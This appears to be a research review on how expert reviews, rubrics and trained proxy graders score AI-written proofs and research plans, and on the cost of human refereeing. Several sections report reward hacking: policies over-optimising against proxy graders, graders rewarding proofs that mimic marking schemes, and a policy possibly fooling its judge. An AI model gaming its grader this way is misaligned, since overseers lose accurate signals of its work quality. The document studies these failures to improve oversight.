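To make a rubric, someone rewrites the referee's points as criteria that apply to other proofs of the same theorem. A rubric based on the invented report might give 2 points for a valid reduction, 4 for bounds that hold for every function without assuming a common one, and 1 for crediting earlier work. Proof B would score 2 out of 7. A less expert grader, human or AI, can then recognise the same mistake in other proofs. However, a correct proof that needs no reduction could lose 2 points, and a proof with an error the rubric doesn't cover might lose none for it.

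In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured how much such criteria help an AI grader. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 145 competition problems and 435 AI-written proofs, which five experts with strong competition backgrounds scored from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, based on reference solutions. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable, and they could depart from a scheme to credit a different valid approach. Two or more experts scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

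The next table gives the average difference, in points, between the AI graders' scores and the experts'.

| Material given with the problem and proof | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.11 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.34 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped every model much more than a reference solution did. With a scheme, DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the experts than o3 did without one. Without either aid, o3 tended to overrate bad proofs, scoring those that experts had given 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. In a training reward, overrating is more dangerous than underrating. But part of the improvement comes from the AI grader using the same scheme as the experts. Agreement fell when Ma and colleagues gave the grader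 a newly generated scheme for the same problem.

The best version, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both aids and takes the median score, which reduces the average difference to 0.93. Ma and colleagues then used it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 out of 7. The choices of a version that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and always choosing the proof that experts rated highest would have averaged 4.62. Ma and colleagues attribute the binary version's low score to its failure to distinguish between proofs with the same label. ProofGrader also did better than tournaments in which o3 compared the proofs in pairs, so scoring proofs against good criteria can work better than ranking them.

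Choosing among finished proofs is easier than rewarding a policy that adapts to the grader. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's runs had given different scores from the experts. They found that it sometimes overrated proofs that mirrored the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though the central claims were false. Training on its scores would reward a policy for writing more such proofs. Speed also matters, because a slow grader delays the whole training run. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model on rubric scores for its proofs and chose the modest GPT-OSS-20B as its grader partly for this reason.

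For research plans, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took the criteria from published papers. One language model read each paper and wrote a research goal along with a list of features that a good plan would need, and another reduced the list to ten. The policy, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans with the list in front of it. For each item, the grader had to name any of seven general guidelines that the plan violated, such as justifying its choices or avoiding needless cost, and the item counted only if it named none. The reward was:

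reward = (items satisfied / total items) − 1 if the plan broke the format rules

A plan that satisfied seven of the ten items earned 0.7, or −0.3 if it ran over 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the limit because longer plans tend to satisfy more items.

Human experts judged only the results of training. Twenty-five machine learning specialists compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three specialists per goal and 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in all. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and scored them 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 for the original model's. They favored the trained model's plans for soundness in 72.5% of cases, but for feasibility in only 36.4%. Since scores for plans barely predict how well projects turn out, as noted earlier, the 70% preference does not show that the plans would work. The weakness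 in feasibility is more informative because reviewers can judge feasibility before anyone runs an experiment.

In a test with a smaller policy, the specific criteria made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the policy's plans satisfied 29.7% of rubric items after training with the full method, compared with 20.9% when the grader had only the general guidelines and 19.8% when it had only the specific criteria. The main run also showed signs of over-optimisation. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising but Claude's stopped, and the plans filled up with superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. Claude was a substitute for an expert, and even the majority vote of three frontier models agreed only modestly with the specialists (Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement).

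### A proxy grader trained on expert judgements

A rubric for one theorem is of little use for another, but a proxy grader trained on many proofs and reports could apply the lesson of Lemma 2 to other theorems. It would write a report on each new proof, ending with a score.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published system, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. Proof B would get 0. The paper doesn't report how many proofs the experts scored, so we can't tell from it how few might be enough.

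They used these scores to train a second model, the verifier, which lists a proof's faults and then predicts the expert's score. Provided it follows the required format, its reward is:

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

If the verifier gives proof B a score of 0.5, it earns a reward of 0.5. But this formula doesn't use the list of faults, so a verifier that correctly gave proof B a 0 solely because of an imaginary error would earn the full reward.

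Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses as well, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores by checking whether the reported faults exist and justify the verdict. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. The meta-verifier catches only false objections, because it is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable even if the proof is obviously wrong. A missed error therefore lowers the verifier's reward only when it makes the predicted score less accurate.

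The verifier then supplied the reward for the policy, which had to write a proof and also assess it:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment scores well if it predicts the verifier's score and describes real faults. A policy that submits proof B can earn 0.24 if its self-assessment identifies Lemma 2 as false, but it earns nothing if the self-assessment rates the proof as correct.

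As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the analysis stands if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives the checks, it gets 1.
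4. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure. If every analysis missed the same error, the proof would get a 1, and the next verifier would learn to approve that error.

In expert grading, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, followed by up to 16 rounds of refinement. There was no comparison run without the expert scores, so their contribution is unclear. The grading rules would also need to change for research, because a proof that relies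 on a published result without proving it again cannot get full marks under them, which would rule out most research papers.

RLLM gives better evidence of how the choice of grader affects a policy, although it involved no human experts and its problems had definite final answers. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and measured its average score in five mathematics competitions.

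| Source of the reward, without reference answers | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| Best reward model that gives a score without reasoning | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy's own model, as grader | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-32B as grader | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on labelled answers from the policy | 43.4% |

They trained the last grader on 18,774 examples that a larger AI model had labelled correct or incorrect. Reasoning before scoring seems to help, since even the policy's own small model was a better grader than reward models several times its size. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that also wrote out its reasoning did no better than those reward models. In every case, the policy received only the score, so even a proxy grader that had learned everything in the report on proof B would pass on a single number. Goel and colleagues suggest developing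 algorithms that also use the written feedback.

A grader's rate of agreement with people on a fixed test may also be a poor guide to how well it works in training. In another experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, a small AI checker agreed with human labels in 83% of difficult cases, but a policy trained on its rewards fell from 13.3% to 9.5% on a set of science and mathematics benchmarks. With a checker that agreed in 95% of cases, the policy reached 31.8%.

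The grader also has to suit the policy's own work. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the grader, Qwen3-32B, on answers from other models instead, the policy reached only 41.1% or 40.4%, slightly less than with the untrained grader. A proxy grader fitted to reviews of one model's proofs may therefore grade another model's proofs poorly. It may also become less accurate on the policy it was built for as training changes how that policy writes, unless experts keep supplying fresh reviews.

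## How few fresh expert reviews can training get by with?

Ye and Benton, whose work on "fuzzy" domains came up at the start, appear to have run the most direct test of how many fresh reviews a proxy grader needs as the policy changes. They used a stronger AI model in place of the human expert, so their results show how efficiently training can use reviews, but not how many human reports it would take. For experiment plans, training with the proxy matched training directly on the stronger model's scores with about a tenth as many reviews. For short stories, a full match took about a third as many reviews, and a twentieth was enough for 80% of the improvement.

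### Why a fixed grader stops being useful

Over-optimisation was a familiar problem long before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy graders on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising.

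They described how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let d be the square root of that divergence. When the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, the gain in gold score is:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how useful the grader is at first, and β how quickly optimising against it does harm. The gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning the gain was d(α − β log d), which also peaks but falls more slowly.

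Random errors in the grader can't easily explain the fall in quality. If a grader's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, an output that scores one point above average is on average r points better, where r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. With r = 0.34, the policy's quality still rises, by about a third as much as its score. For quality to fall as the score rises, the noise has to violate these assumptions or the grader has to make errors that optimisation can exploit.

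With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' graders did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the final gold score, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Larger graders seemed to need about as many comparisons as smaller ones, although other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. Larger policies didn't over-optimise more than smaller ones. All of these models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the labels were choices without reasons.

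Beyond that threshold, more comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for how the best achievable gain grows:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Suppose a developer collects M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. If K isn't the limit, going from 2,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 14%. The rule also implies that K should grow no faster than log M, so a developer with few labels should stop training early.

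The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter judge, three much smaller graders and up to 300,000 comparisons. But their proof assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, without any information about how good the answers are, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps collecting reviews of the policy's latest work.

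### Training in rounds

Ye and Benton do collect reviews this way. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The expert reviews a batch of the policy's outputs, and the developers build a proxy grader from the reviews.
2. The policy trains against the proxy grader until over-optimisation sets in.
3. The expert reviews a fresh sample of what the policy now writes.
4. The developers update the grader with the new reviews, and the policy continues training from where it stopped.

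In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on given topics. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique of each story and then scoring it from 0 to 100. Its instructions specified its tastes, including a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings.

In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a short proposal for alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. A full-time researcher had to be able to finish the experiment in about a week. The plan had to name the exact models, data and measures, and explain why this experiment would yield the most information for the time it took. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the plans, not the results of carrying them out, on a scale where 0 meant a plan that an uninformed outsider might write, 50 one from a median alignment researcher, and 100 one from a world-class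 researcher.

Ye and Benton report their results as the performance gap recovered. If S is the expert's average score for a policy's outputs, this is:

gap recovered = (S after training on the proxy − S before training) / (S after training on the expert − S before training)

In a hypothetical example, a policy starts at a score of 40 and reaches 80 when trained directly on the expert's scores. If it reaches only 54 when trained with a proxy grader, it has recovered 14 of the 40 points, or 35% of the gap. Recovering 100% would mean only that the proxy worked as well as the expert as a source of reward.

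### A prompt is not enough

The cheapest way to use reviews is to put their content in the grader's prompt. Ye and Benton had a language model compare the expert's reviews with a weaker grader's reviews of the same outputs, look for the weaker grader's blind spots, and write a detailed rubric to correct them. They told it to focus on why one output deserved more than another, because reinforcement learning depends on differences within a group of outputs. They also tried giving the grader examples of reviewed outputs.

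These methods recovered up to 35% of the gap, with 50 times fewer reviews for stories and 30 times fewer for plans. For plans, however, a proxy grader that had seen no reviews recovered 39%. Haiku 4.5's grader was already much better than Qwen3-8B's, so a rubric may have given it little new information. A developer with a capable grader could collect reviews and turn them into a rubric without any improvement.

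Fine-tuning the grader on the reviews, so that it learned to write both the critique and the score, worked far better.

| Task | Setting | Reviews before training | Training steps per round | New reviews per round | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories | Light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Stories | Ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |
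| Plans | Heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans | Light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

Qwen3-8B wrote 64 stories at each training step and Haiku 4.5 wrote 128 plans, so a round in the ultra-light story setting or the light plan setting produced about 32,000 outputs. The expert contributed one new review for every 21 outputs in those two settings, and about one for every five in the heavy story setting.

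The number of reviews doesn't seem to be the main reason the smaller story runs stopped at 80%, since the light setting used three times as many reviews as the ultra-light one and did about equally well. Ye and Benton mostly blame instability in the later rounds of training. Better hyperparameters might have prevented it, but they kept these the same across experiments to make the comparison fair.

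The first batch of reviews is harder to shrink. Fine-tuning the story grader on a small number of reviews lowered its agreement with the expert, and agreement recovered only with more reviews and more passes over them. Ye and Benton estimate that the first batch needs between 1,000 and 10,000 reviews. That is far more than the 100 referee recommendations in First Proof's second batch, and at several hours per report, it would be a large project for human specialists.

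### Do the reviews have to be fresh?

Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch with each of the story graders from three successive rounds. All three graders agreed with the expert about equally well while the policy was close to its starting point. After several hundred steps, the later graders agreed better. The graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first, trained only on reviews of the untrained policy's stories, did not. The later graders had learned from more reviews as well as more recent ones, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

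The evidence is weaker for plans, where over-optimisation was more sudden and further rounds often did little to bring the grader closer to the expert. Most of the benefit may have come from the first few thousand reviews.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of updating more clearly in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained graders to choose the better of two answers and write a critique. They also trained a helper model to predict how closely a grader's critique would match a human one, so that they could reward good critiques on examples that had no human critique. The helper stayed accurate only when they kept updating it as the grader changed. The grader trained with the updated helper did about as well as one trained with human critiques for every example.

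Updating the grader required no new human work. The answers under review never changed, so the grader's new critiques could be compared with the same human ones. A policy that writes new proofs doesn't have this advantage, because a referee's report on an old proof may not cover the mistakes in a new one.

### What the written reasons add

Ye and Benton also trained a story grader to predict only the expert's score, discarding the critiques. This grader had as many reviews as the heavy setting, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but only temporarily. Graders trained on full reviews lasted much longer before the policy over-optimised against them.

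Part of that difference may come from how the graders work rather than what they learned. The score-only grader gave a score immediately, while the others wrote a critique first. Aggarwal and colleagues found that reasoning before scoring can make a grader more useful even without human reviews.

Ye and Benton showed the proxy grader the expert's review of a story and had it write its own review. They threw out any that mentioned the expert's review, then fine-tuned the grader on the rest without showing it the expert's review. This method, called context distillation, teaches the grader to reach the expert's conclusions in its own words. With 3,000 initial reviews and 1,500 per round, it recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as ordinary fine-tuning on that many reviews. It worked equally well when the grader saw only the expert's written feedback, not the score.

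This is encouraging for human referees, who are used to explaining what is wrong with a paper but not to scoring it out of 100. However, the written review has to make clear how much each fault matters, which the AI reviewer in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues failed to do.

Human critiques also improve graders, although the published tests cover everyday assistant answers, not research. A grader that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Wang and colleagues found that typically 20–30% of models' correct choices came with a flawed critique, and ordinary training would still reward these because it looks only at the choice. When they added a reward for making the same main points as a human critique, accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. They then trained one policy with this grader and another with a grader trained only on choices. Four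 AI judges preferred the first policy's answers in 52% of comparisons and the second's in 39%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, varied the number of human critiques. Their training set always contained 60,000 comparisons, of which none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 came with a critique. The graders improved with each increase, and even the smaller sets helped. A helper model used the critiques to learn what points a good review of a given pair of answers should cover, and marked each point in the grader's own review as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the numbers of each, the grader's extra reward for a correct choice was proportional to:

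2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A review that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or about 0.57. Misstating a point lowers the score more than leaving it out, which gives the grader some reason not to guess.

The benefit of the critiques depended on how the developers used them. Fine-tuning alone, which taught graders to write like the human critics, lowered a Qwen3-4B grader's average accuracy from 62.9% to 61.4% but raised a larger Gemma grader's from 63.1% to 65.2%. With Li and colleagues' full method, the two reached 69.2% and 70.3%. Training a policy with the resulting Gemma grader raised the policy's score on an instruction-following test from 84.8 to 87.1, while training with a grader that had learned only from choices lowered it to 83.7.

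### Knowing when the grader has gone wrong

To decide when to ask for more reviews, a developer needs a way to tell whether the proxy grader still rewards what the expert would. For each prompt, Ye and Benton calculate the correlation between the proxy's advantages (scores relative to the prompt's mean) and the expert's, then average the correlations across prompts.

Suppose the policy writes four equally likely stories for one prompt. The scores are invented.

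| Story | Expert's score | Expert's score minus mean | Proxy's score | Proxy's score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 50 | −10 |
| C | 50 | −5 | 65 | 5 |
| D | 40 | −15 | 50 | −10 |

The correlation is 0.63, even though the proxy puts B and C in the wrong order. Now suppose a training step changes each story's probability in proportion to the proxy's advantage, by 1% for every point. Story A goes from 25% to 28.75%, C to 26.25%, and B and D fall to 22.5% each. The expert's average score rises from 55 to 55.75. In general, the change in the expert's average is approximately:

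step size × average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage)

Whenever the correlation for a prompt is positive, so is this product, and a small enough step should help.

This first-order estimate holds only for very small changes. It assumes that training adjusts the probability of each story separately, but a change to the model's weights that makes story A more likely will also make other stories that share its features more likely, including some the policy has rarely written so far. If the proxy rates those stories highly and the expert doesn't, four scores from before the step won't reveal the disagreement.

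In Ye and Benton's runs, the estimate was usually too optimistic. It predicted improvement at most points where the expert's score was falling, and when it did predict a fall, as at step 560 of one run, it predicted far too small a one. They suggest that quality can collapse faster than it improves, because a policy that slips into incoherence, fabrication or excessive length gets much worse at once. The correlation was still useful for choosing between graders built in similar ways, and it fell faster for graders that were easier to exploit.

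Testing the old grader takes about 1,000 expert-scored outputs, or two-thirds of the new reviews in an ultra-light round. The developer could presumably reuse those reviews to train the new grader.

### Choosing which outputs to review

If some outputs would teach the grader more than others, experts could read only those. Ye and Benton tried using disagreement to select reviews and found that it didn't help.

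Google DeepMind's results on a related method look much better. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters on choices between pairs of answers. Their reward model estimated its own uncertainty, which the algorithm used to select the pairs. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched a conventional one that used 200,000. They project that a million choices would match a billion under the conventional method, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

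Uncertainty accounts for only part of the improvement. The algorithm also updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, and it added a small positive amount to each reward, which prevented the collapse that had affected earlier methods of this kind. The choices came from a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answers immediately. Twenty thousand choices in batches of 64 require about 300 updates. If each batch took referees ten hours, the run would last about four months, even with referees working around the clock. The larger, less frequent rounds that Ye and Benton used suit written reports better. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that collected labels in rounds of 25,600 choices, and they note that such methods improve as the rounds get shorter.

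### From an AI expert to human specialists

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment that measures how many fresh reviews from human specialists are enough. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest, but it gives no number of expert labels to compare with. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports cutting the human effort of labelling proofs more than twelvefold by having several language models grade each proof and people audit the results. That saving applies to building the grader's training set, and a policy trained against the grader might still exploit errors that the models share.

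Earlier work suggested that modest amounts of written human feedback could be useful. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* fine-tuned a 40-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 records of such feedback. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes a method that needs only a small amount of human feedback during training and none afterwards. It demonstrates the method on summarising text and writing programs, neither of which is close to refereeing research.

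Ye and Benton's results cover two tasks and two models, with one or two runs per method. The results differed more between methods than between repeated runs, but changing only the random seed could still noticeably change the outcome.

Human reviewers would also be less consistent than Opus, which applied one set of instructions to every output, though its reviews still varied somewhat. Bornmann and colleagues found a reliability of just 0.34 for a single journal reviewer. If reviewers' errors are independent, a proxy's scores would correlate with such a reviewer's only √0.34, or 58%, as strongly as with a perfectly reliable reviewer's. Detecting the weaker correlation equally clearly would take about 1/0.34, or three times, as many reviews. Checking a grader would then take roughly 3,000 scored outputs instead of 1,000, and training it would probably take more reviews too.

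The experiments also can't show whether the policy learned to exploit the expert, because Opus supplied both the reviews and the final scores. A policy that fooled Opus would recover 100% of the gap. Sandwiching would require a better judge than Opus, such as a panel of human alignment researchers, to score the plans before and after training.

Both policies were also weaker than their judge. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 come from the same developer and may rate plans by similar criteria, which would make the expert easier to imitate. If the experts were mathematicians, the proxy grader might lack the knowledge behind their reviews. A few thousand reports could teach it that referees object when a proof assumes a common bound without justification. But it would still have to find a counterexample to recognise that a particular lemma is false, and nothing in Ye and Benton's results suggests that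 reviews can give a model that ability if it doesn't already have it.

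## What stands in the way of collecting such reviews at scale?

Ye and Benton's AI expert could write thousands of reviews on demand. To get that many from people, a developer has to find specialists in the right subfields, persuade them to take part, wait for their reviews, and be reasonably sure that they read the work.

### How much expert time would it take?

First Proof gives a rough measure of how much expert time reviews take. Its 30 referees met for two days to review 39 solutions, with two or three referees on each. If they spent both days entirely on reviewing, each solution took about 1.5 referee-days. At that rate, 3,000 outputs would take about 4,600 referee-days, and 100,000 outputs would take about 154,000 referee-days, or 700 years of one person's work at 220 working days a year.

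These totals are only illustrative and depend heavily on how thorough the reviews are. The next table varies the assumptions, using eight-hour days and Greiffenhagen's average of eight to ten hours for a journal report in mathematics.

| Review of each output | Referee-days per output | Working years for 3,000 outputs | Working years for 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report at First Proof's pace | 0.6 | 8 | 273 |
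| Two or three reports at First Proof's pace | 1.5 | 21 | 700 |
| One journal report of eight hours | 1 | 14 | 455 |
| Three journal reports of ten hours | 3.75 | 51 | 1,700 |

Generating a proof takes far less time and money than reviewing one. The cheapest system in First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, cost about $12 per solution. Abouzaid and colleagues recorded that it took 5.8 hours to produce nine of its ten answers, or about 39 minutes each. Reviewing one solution at First Proof's pace takes about 12 hours. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that would cost about $1,200, a hundred times as much as generating the solution.

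A large developer could still afford that for a small training set, since three thousand outputs would cost about $3.7 million. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge allege that OpenAI spent about $15 million of computing power on a single problem, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). They also allege that the company used their data and ideas, and OpenAI denies the allegations.

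Money can't easily increase the number of people who can judge a given proof. If a subfield has only five qualified referees and each spends 20 days a year reviewing for a developer, together they can review about 65 solutions a year at First Proof's pace. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, answering one problem at a time, could write that many in less than two days.

### Sifting 700 answers to Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project in which a small group of mathematicians had to work through a large number of AI-written answers. In December 2025, the team gave Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model, the 700 problems then marked as open on mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős. The team could not have evaluated an answer to every problem, so they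 let Aletheia's own AI verifier choose which answers people would read.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people found technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | 4 |

The mathematicians gave definite verdicts on 200 answers and found 137 of them fundamentally flawed. They marked another 12 as ambiguous. The AI verifier reduced their reading by about 70%, but almost two-thirds of what it passed on was wrong. Nobody graded the answers it rejected, so the number of good ones among them is unknown.

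Most of the team also did not specialise in the relevant fields, so they first eliminated answers quickly, accepting noisier judgements. That left 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists, who consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

Fifty of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers were mathematically empty because they interpreted the problem in a way Erdős hadn't intended, often one that made it trivial. Some problems were worded incorrectly on the website, and in other cases Aletheia chose the wrong one of two standard meanings of a technical term. A developer who asked referees only whether each proof was valid would therefore have given almost 80% of the rewards to these answers.

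Checking the proofs took Feng and colleagues less effort than finding out whether someone had already published a solution and whether the answer addressed the intended problem. At one stage they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they searched further and consulted outside experts. All five were dropped because of earlier literature, not mathematical errors. If Aletheia had been training on the early verdicts, it would have been rewarded for five solutions that weren't new.

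Reviewers also sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was correct. Five mathematicians graded one answer that relied on "standard comparison theorems" for a key deduction. Four accepted it and one rejected it as not rigorous enough, and they still disagreed after discussing it. For the paper, the team used an answer from another run.

Another way to divide the work is to send each answer to someone who already knows the problem. *Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts at open problems taken from recent papers. The system found a few hundred solutions, which its developers sent to the papers' authors. Some of those authors plan to include the results in revised versions. Authors have a reason to read a solution to a problem from their own paper, and they need little time to understand the question. They have less reason to read twenty failed attempts, but a developer would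 need reviews of those too.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. At First Proof's pace, one referee would need about 1,100 working days, or five years, to review the manuscripts.

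OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

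About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the remaining proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the results. There seems to be no public count of how many manuscripts an outside specialist has read in full.

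Even choosing which manuscripts to read takes expertise. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

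Poor writing adds to reviewers' work. In the Information Age article, one mathematician said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown out the manuscript on one of his favourite problems because it was unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had seen cited other people's work better.

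Missing citations can also take up a lot of a reviewer's time. Scientific American reports that after an earlier OpenAI release in August, experts spent days on a paper of nearly 250 pages before complaining that two of its most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. Tamara Kolda, who contributed a problem to First Proof's first batch, describes a smaller case in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Two AI systems solved her problem with the same unfamiliar technique and cited no source. The similarity made her suspect the technique was already known, and she had to track down the source herself.

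Developers could save some of this time by letting referees reject a text they can't follow, even if they haven't worked out whether it is right. That would also reward the policy for writing clearly. But a referee who rejects unclear work early will also reject some correct proofs, and a proxy grader can't learn any mathematics from a short report that only criticizes the writing.

### When a formal proof comes with the paper

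OpenAI's most prominent result came with a complete formal proof, but outside experts still needed weeks to understand the result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on 8 September, presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. This would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

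Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the discrepancy is probably not fatal. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two distinct proofs. A referee who relied on the code when commenting on the paper would have treated two different arguments as one.

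Experts finished sooner when they had a narrower question to answer. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Proving this is one part of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied with the proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the statement in the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines, matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language.

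The physicists' approach saves a lot of time, but they could vouch for the conclusion without being able to say which ideas worked, which were new or how to simplify the argument. Experts can also disagree about whether the statement is the right one. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, disputes that the result solves half of the Millennium problem and calls the assessments of OpenAI's related physics claims highly incomplete.

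### Why late reports are less useful

First Proof showed that referees can work much faster than the year or more that mathematics journals usually take. Its test runs ended on 1 June 2026, the referees met on 4 and 5 June, and the organisers published the verdicts on 10 June. The organisers could move this quickly only because they had recruited the referees beforehand, in several rounds of invitations, and brought them together in one building. A developer would need a similar panel available throughout a training run.

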